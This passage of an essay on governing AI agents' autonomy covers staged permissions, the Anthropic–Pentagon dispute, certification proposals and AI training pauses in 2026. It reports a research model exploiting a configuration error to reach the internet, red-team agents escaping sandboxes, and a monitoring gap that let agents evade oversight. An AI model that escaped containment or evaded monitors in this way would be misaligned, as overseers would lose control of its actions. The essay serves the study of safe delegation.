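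This is close to what Christiano means by low stakes. The errors were frequent enough to study, none mattered much, and Anthropic could change the model, its tools and its instructions between attempts. By the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues described the shop as profitable. A simulated shop would probably have missed some of the faults, because it took real customers to reveal that the model gave in to anyone who asked nicely. Real trade also makes it harder for a model to treat its situation as a test.

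Some of the trial's findings are relevant to larger businesses. An agent that can't refuse a colleague a discount on a snack could also lose a company a lot of money on refunds or contracts. Larger sums may not make the agent firmer, so a fault found at low stakes is good reason to expect the same fault at high stakes until someone fixes it.

The later profits show that the agent became better at buying small goods and selling them to customers who mostly wished it well, but they don't support an equally strong conclusion in the other direction. Professional fraudsters would make requests that office staff never thought of. The agent also never had the chance to sign a loan, empty a large account or conceal a loss that could bankrupt the shop's owner, so its record doesn't show whether it would.

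## How autonomy moves from low-stakes to high-stakes work

An agent can end up doing high-stakes work without anyone deciding that it is ready. The web-shop owner might give her agent power over every order by adding a password to fix something small, without ever choosing to trust it with that much. This can happen in at least four ways.

### Four routes

A general-purpose model that does low-stakes work, such as writing product descriptions, can also draft contracts or analyse intelligence reports, so people who have seen it do one job well are inclined to try it on another. Success doesn't always carry over, even between similar jobs. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic's shopkeeping agent improved a great deal in the company's own offices with better models and a second agent as its chief executive. The same system lost more than $1,000,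 gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where the job was nearly the same but the customers were different.

Permissions and habits also persist after the work they suited has changed. Suppose the owner lets the agent run any Python program while it works on a test copy of the shop. Three months later she connects it to the live shop, and the old rule still applies because nothing has prompted her to review it. By then she may also have stopped reading the agent's work closely. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming, cites research in which developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident that it was secure.

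Giving an agent the access it needs for a routine task sometimes also lets it take consequential actions. An agent needs permission to change a live website even if its task is only to correct one word. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools, lets outside developers add abilities to any compatible agent. An owner who connects a tool to look up parcels may also give the agent the power to cancel them.

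Competition can also speed up delegation. If a rival shop lets an agent settle complaints overnight, the owner may feel she has to do the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that companies released agents much faster in 2025 and that the agents' autonomy rose at the same time. But a rival's decision is weak evidence that delegating is safe, because the rival may have better backups or may not have had an accident yet.

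### A spelling mistake and a live database

The harm an agent can do depends on the actions it can take, which may be hard to infer from its assigned task. The table compares three sessions in the web shop.

| Task | What the agent can reach | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the whole checkout | A test copy with invented orders | The owner deletes the copy and starts again |
| Correct a spelling mistake | The text of one product page | Customers see a wrong description for a few hours |
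| Correct a spelling mistake | The live database and its backups | The shop loses every order it has on record |

The last outcome could follow from ordinary steps. The agent corrects the word and runs the shop's automatic tests to check that the page still works. The tests begin by emptying the database, which is normal practice on a test copy. But a settings file left over from last week's repair contains the address and password of the live database, so the tests empty that instead. Nobody has asked the agent to delete anything, and it has no unusual aim.

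Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 per session and the loss would be £1 million. The average loss is then £10 per session, which may be more than the correction is worth. A better model might lower the probability. The owner can lower the loss herself by giving the agent read-only access to the database and keeping the backups in an account it can't open.

Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy for coding agents by what the agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve, and they list how far the effects can reach at each level. Two steps matter most for security. The first is when an agent starts to run commands instead of only proposing changes, because a fault can then affect the developer's machine and any services connected to it. The second is when people stop approving each step and review only the finished result, because a fault can then reach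 shared systems before anyone has checked the agent's work. The same product can work at different levels on different days, so a company's decision to approve a coding agent doesn't by itself determine how much harm the agent could do.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In 2026, the American military and Anthropic disagreed over high-stakes uses of Claude, a general-purpose model, and the dispute went to two federal courts. The military had used Claude since 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In January 2026, the Department of Defense asked to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected new contract wording in late February,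 saying the wording had "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use.

Besides ending the contract, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. It took these measures on 27 February and 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes them in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the official record behind them "slim".

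Anthropic said in a public statement that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to control them. It said it had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the "basic unpredictability" of current models. He thought Congress should set the limits and conceded that a private company can't keep deciding such questions in the long term.

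The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, but it objected to letting a supplier decide. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. The danger is that the software refuses to work in the middle of an operation and people die as a result.

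The courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the broader measures as unlawful and as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable finding of risk, not hostile intent. The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

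The department has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), while the California ruling still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not decided by early December.

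Anthropic feared that a model would make a deadly mistake with nobody there to stop it, while the government feared that a model would refuse a lawful order. A military system could be unreliable in either way, and a model's good record in office work is weak evidence that it would avoid either failure.

The government's case is strongest on who should decide, because voters can hold it accountable for the use of force but can't do the same to a software company. But having the right to decide doesn't show that a system works. A contract that allows every lawful use leaves readiness to be judged by whatever testing the military does later, and the public may never see the results. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former officials argue that developers will have less reason to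 set safeguards if the government can blacklist a company over one it dislikes.

### Widening autonomy in stages

Someone who wants an agent to take on more consequential work can let it do so in steps, each small enough to survive if it goes wrong. For refunds in the web shop, the procedure could look like this:

1. *Define the permitted actions.* The agent may refund up to £20 per order and £200 per day. The payment provider enforces both limits, so they hold even if the agent misreads its instructions.
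2. *State the evidence required.* The owner writes down what would justify a higher limit before she sees any results.
3. *Widen one thing at a time.* When she raises the limit, she keeps the same model and the same tools.
4. *Monitor.* She checks a random sample of refunds and occasionally submits a false claim herself.
5. *Withdraw on failure.* If the agent pays a false claim, it goes back to the previous limit until she knows why.

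The daily limit also caps the damage. If the owner would notice a fault within a week, it can't cost her more than £1,400.

Deciding how much evidence to require is harder. Review stops being worth its cost once the chance of a bad action falls below c/(hL), where *c* is the cost of a review, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *L* the loss. By the rule of three, a clean record gives the owner 95% confidence of that after about

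n = 3hL/c

cases. Suppose a review takes £1 of her time, she catches half of the bad refunds and a bad refund loses the full amount.

| Largest refund | Clean cases needed | Refunds of this size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 30 | Ten a day | 3 days |
| £200 | 300 | One a day | 10 months |
| £2,000 | 3,000 | One a month | 250 years |

When a business owner lets an AI system approve refunds, the evidence she needs that it is reliable rises in proportion to the possible loss, but large refunds are usually rarer. At some point she can't collect enough evidence, however long she waits. She then has to keep approving the largest refunds herself or reduce the loss from a mistake, for instance by delaying large payments for a day so that she can cancel them. The proportional increase in evidence is a minimum, because a clean record is less informative when cases are similar or failures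 go unnoticed.

She can collect the cases before she gives up any control. For each refund of up to £200, she decides what she would do, then looks at what the agent proposes. When they disagree and the agent turns out to be wrong, she counts it as a failure. This takes her longer than ordinary approval, but she is less likely to accept a proposal just because it is in front of her.

### Existing and proposed rules

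In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent acts at that level and no higher, and the body would test the claim privately. If the developer then added a tool that could change a database, the certificate would be invalid until the body reviewed the agent again.

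That last rule addresses the danger in the spelling-mistake session if someone notices that the leftover password amounts to a new tool. But a certificate shows how much an agent involves its user, not how safe it is. An agent could ask for approval as often as its developer promised and still ask about the wrong things. The proposal also covers what happens when an agent changes, but not what happens when a certified agent causes harm.

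A companion report to the Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents, based partly on the practices of leading developers. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs, which would have kept the live password out of the session. Other principles cover testing before release, checks while the agent is running, and people's ability to interrupt it. The report warns that methods for some of these principles are much less mature than for others, especially where several agents interact. It also finds that no single company can make an agent safe, because developers, customers and cloud providers each control part of it.

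*Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other values "during the current phase of development", because training is imperfect and a model might have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. Tying the priority to the current phase leaves room for more autonomy later. Anthropic also argues that clear rules make most sense where errors would be very serious, and it generally prefers judgment elsewhere. By that reasoning, an agent that moves to higher-stakes work should get firmer limits even if its record is good. But the constitution describes what Anthropic intends, and the company says Claude may not always behave that way. It also covers only general-access models, and some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it.

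Of these documents, only the European Union's AI Act is law. Its Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them. The duties for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, such as the administration of justice or a safety function in a regulated product. An AI agent for a web shop would probably not count as high-risk, even if it could delete every order.

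| Rule | What it limits | Who applies it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | How far an agent may act without its user | An independent body | Proposal |
| Singapore principles | Access, testing, monitoring and interruption | Developers, customers and cloud providers | Guidance |
| Claude's constitution | What the model should do about human oversight | Anthropic, through training | In use |
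| Article 14 | How developers design high-risk systems | Developers and public authorities | Starts in 2027 or 2028 |

Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They argue that it relies on a system's risks staying fairly stable after release, whereas an agent's risks can change when a user connects a tool. Feng and colleagues' renewal rule would handle such a change better, but it depends on the developer reporting the change. A payment provider or database can enforce limits on the agent without such a report.

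### Taking autonomy back

Expanding AI autonomy in stages is safe only to the extent that AI companies can reverse it, and they had to do so several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and suspended internal use of them with tools.

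OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no easy escape route that agents could have hidden from its monitors. By contrast, there seems to be no public account of when all of Anthropic's paused work restarted.

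The pause in September shows that a company can take autonomy back from its most capable models and return it after repairs, but not that the repairs were sufficient. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but that they had not verified this. In a staged procedure, someone other than the developer would check the repairs before the agent got its permissions back.

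Neither company seems to have published how much its pauses set it back. If a new model takes six months to develop, losing 11 days delays it by about 6%. The actual setback may have been smaller, since researchers can use the freed computing power for other experiments, as OpenAI's did in August. Some of the time also went into useful work, such as OpenAI's tests, which uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's maintainers have released corrected versions. A pause of months would set a company back much more, particularly if competitors kept going, so these short pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a long one.

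In all of these cases the developer chose to stop, but in the dispute over autonomous weapons the customer, the Pentagon, decided to stop using Claude. It did not need Anthropic's agreement, but its deadline for ending all activities that involved the company was 30 September, nearly seven months after the formal designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. An organisation that has built a model into its daily work may need months to remove it, even when it regards the model as a danger.

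The case also suggests that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model it has already handed over. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude made for government use after deployment, although the court noted that the company could in theory supply updates. If Anthropic can't reach a deployed copy, the customer would have to restrict it in an emergency.

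Outsiders have a harder time stopping training inside a company that wants to continue. METR and Redwood Research could report weaknesses but had no power to order a halt. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the occasional checks regulators now make don't equip them to oversee agents effectively or to step in when necessary. A government could pass a law letting it order a pause, but it would also need people who could tell whether the company had obeyed.

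Withdrawing an agent's autonomy without the developer's consent therefore works best for someone who controls what the agent depends on. The web-shop owner can cancel the agent's password with the payment provider, regardless of what the developer wants or the agent does. She should try this once while nothing is wrong, to find out whether the shop can still make refunds by hand.

### Objections to staged expansion

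Rules of this kind could cause delays without improving safety. If a law required a person to approve every refund above £200, an owner could comply by clicking "yes" without reading. Her customers would wait longer, and she might trust the refunds more because someone had approved them. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers suggests this is a serious problem for any rule that counts approvals. A rule could instead require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors. The problem applies less to spending limits and restricted passwords, which work without anyone's attention.

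Others may object that an agent can't earn discretion through a good record alone. A doctor has discretion partly because she answers for how she uses it and can lose her licence, while an agent has no licence or savings to lose. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands problem", in which the companies that build the model, turn it into a product and deploy it share responsibility. If the agent refunds a fraudster, each company may blame another.

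Accountability has to rest with people, so each stage should have a named person who can withdraw the agent's permissions and who answers for the losses. This works for refunds, but less well when a failure could cost more than anyone could repay. In those cases, a good record and a responsible person are not enough to justify moving to the next stage.

A ladder of stages may also encourage people to climb it. Once an owner has written down what would justify a higher limit, she may treat the higher limit as the goal, and a vendor has every reason to help her reach it. Repeated attempts make this worse. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a developer whose agent fails the test can submit an updated version. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer submits ten such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

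1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The certifying body could count every attempt and make the test stricter each time. Permissions could also expire after a set period unless someone renews them, so a forgotten permission would lapse. And the owner can decide in advance that the agent can never earn some permissions, such as deleting her backups, no matter how many refunds it handles correctly.
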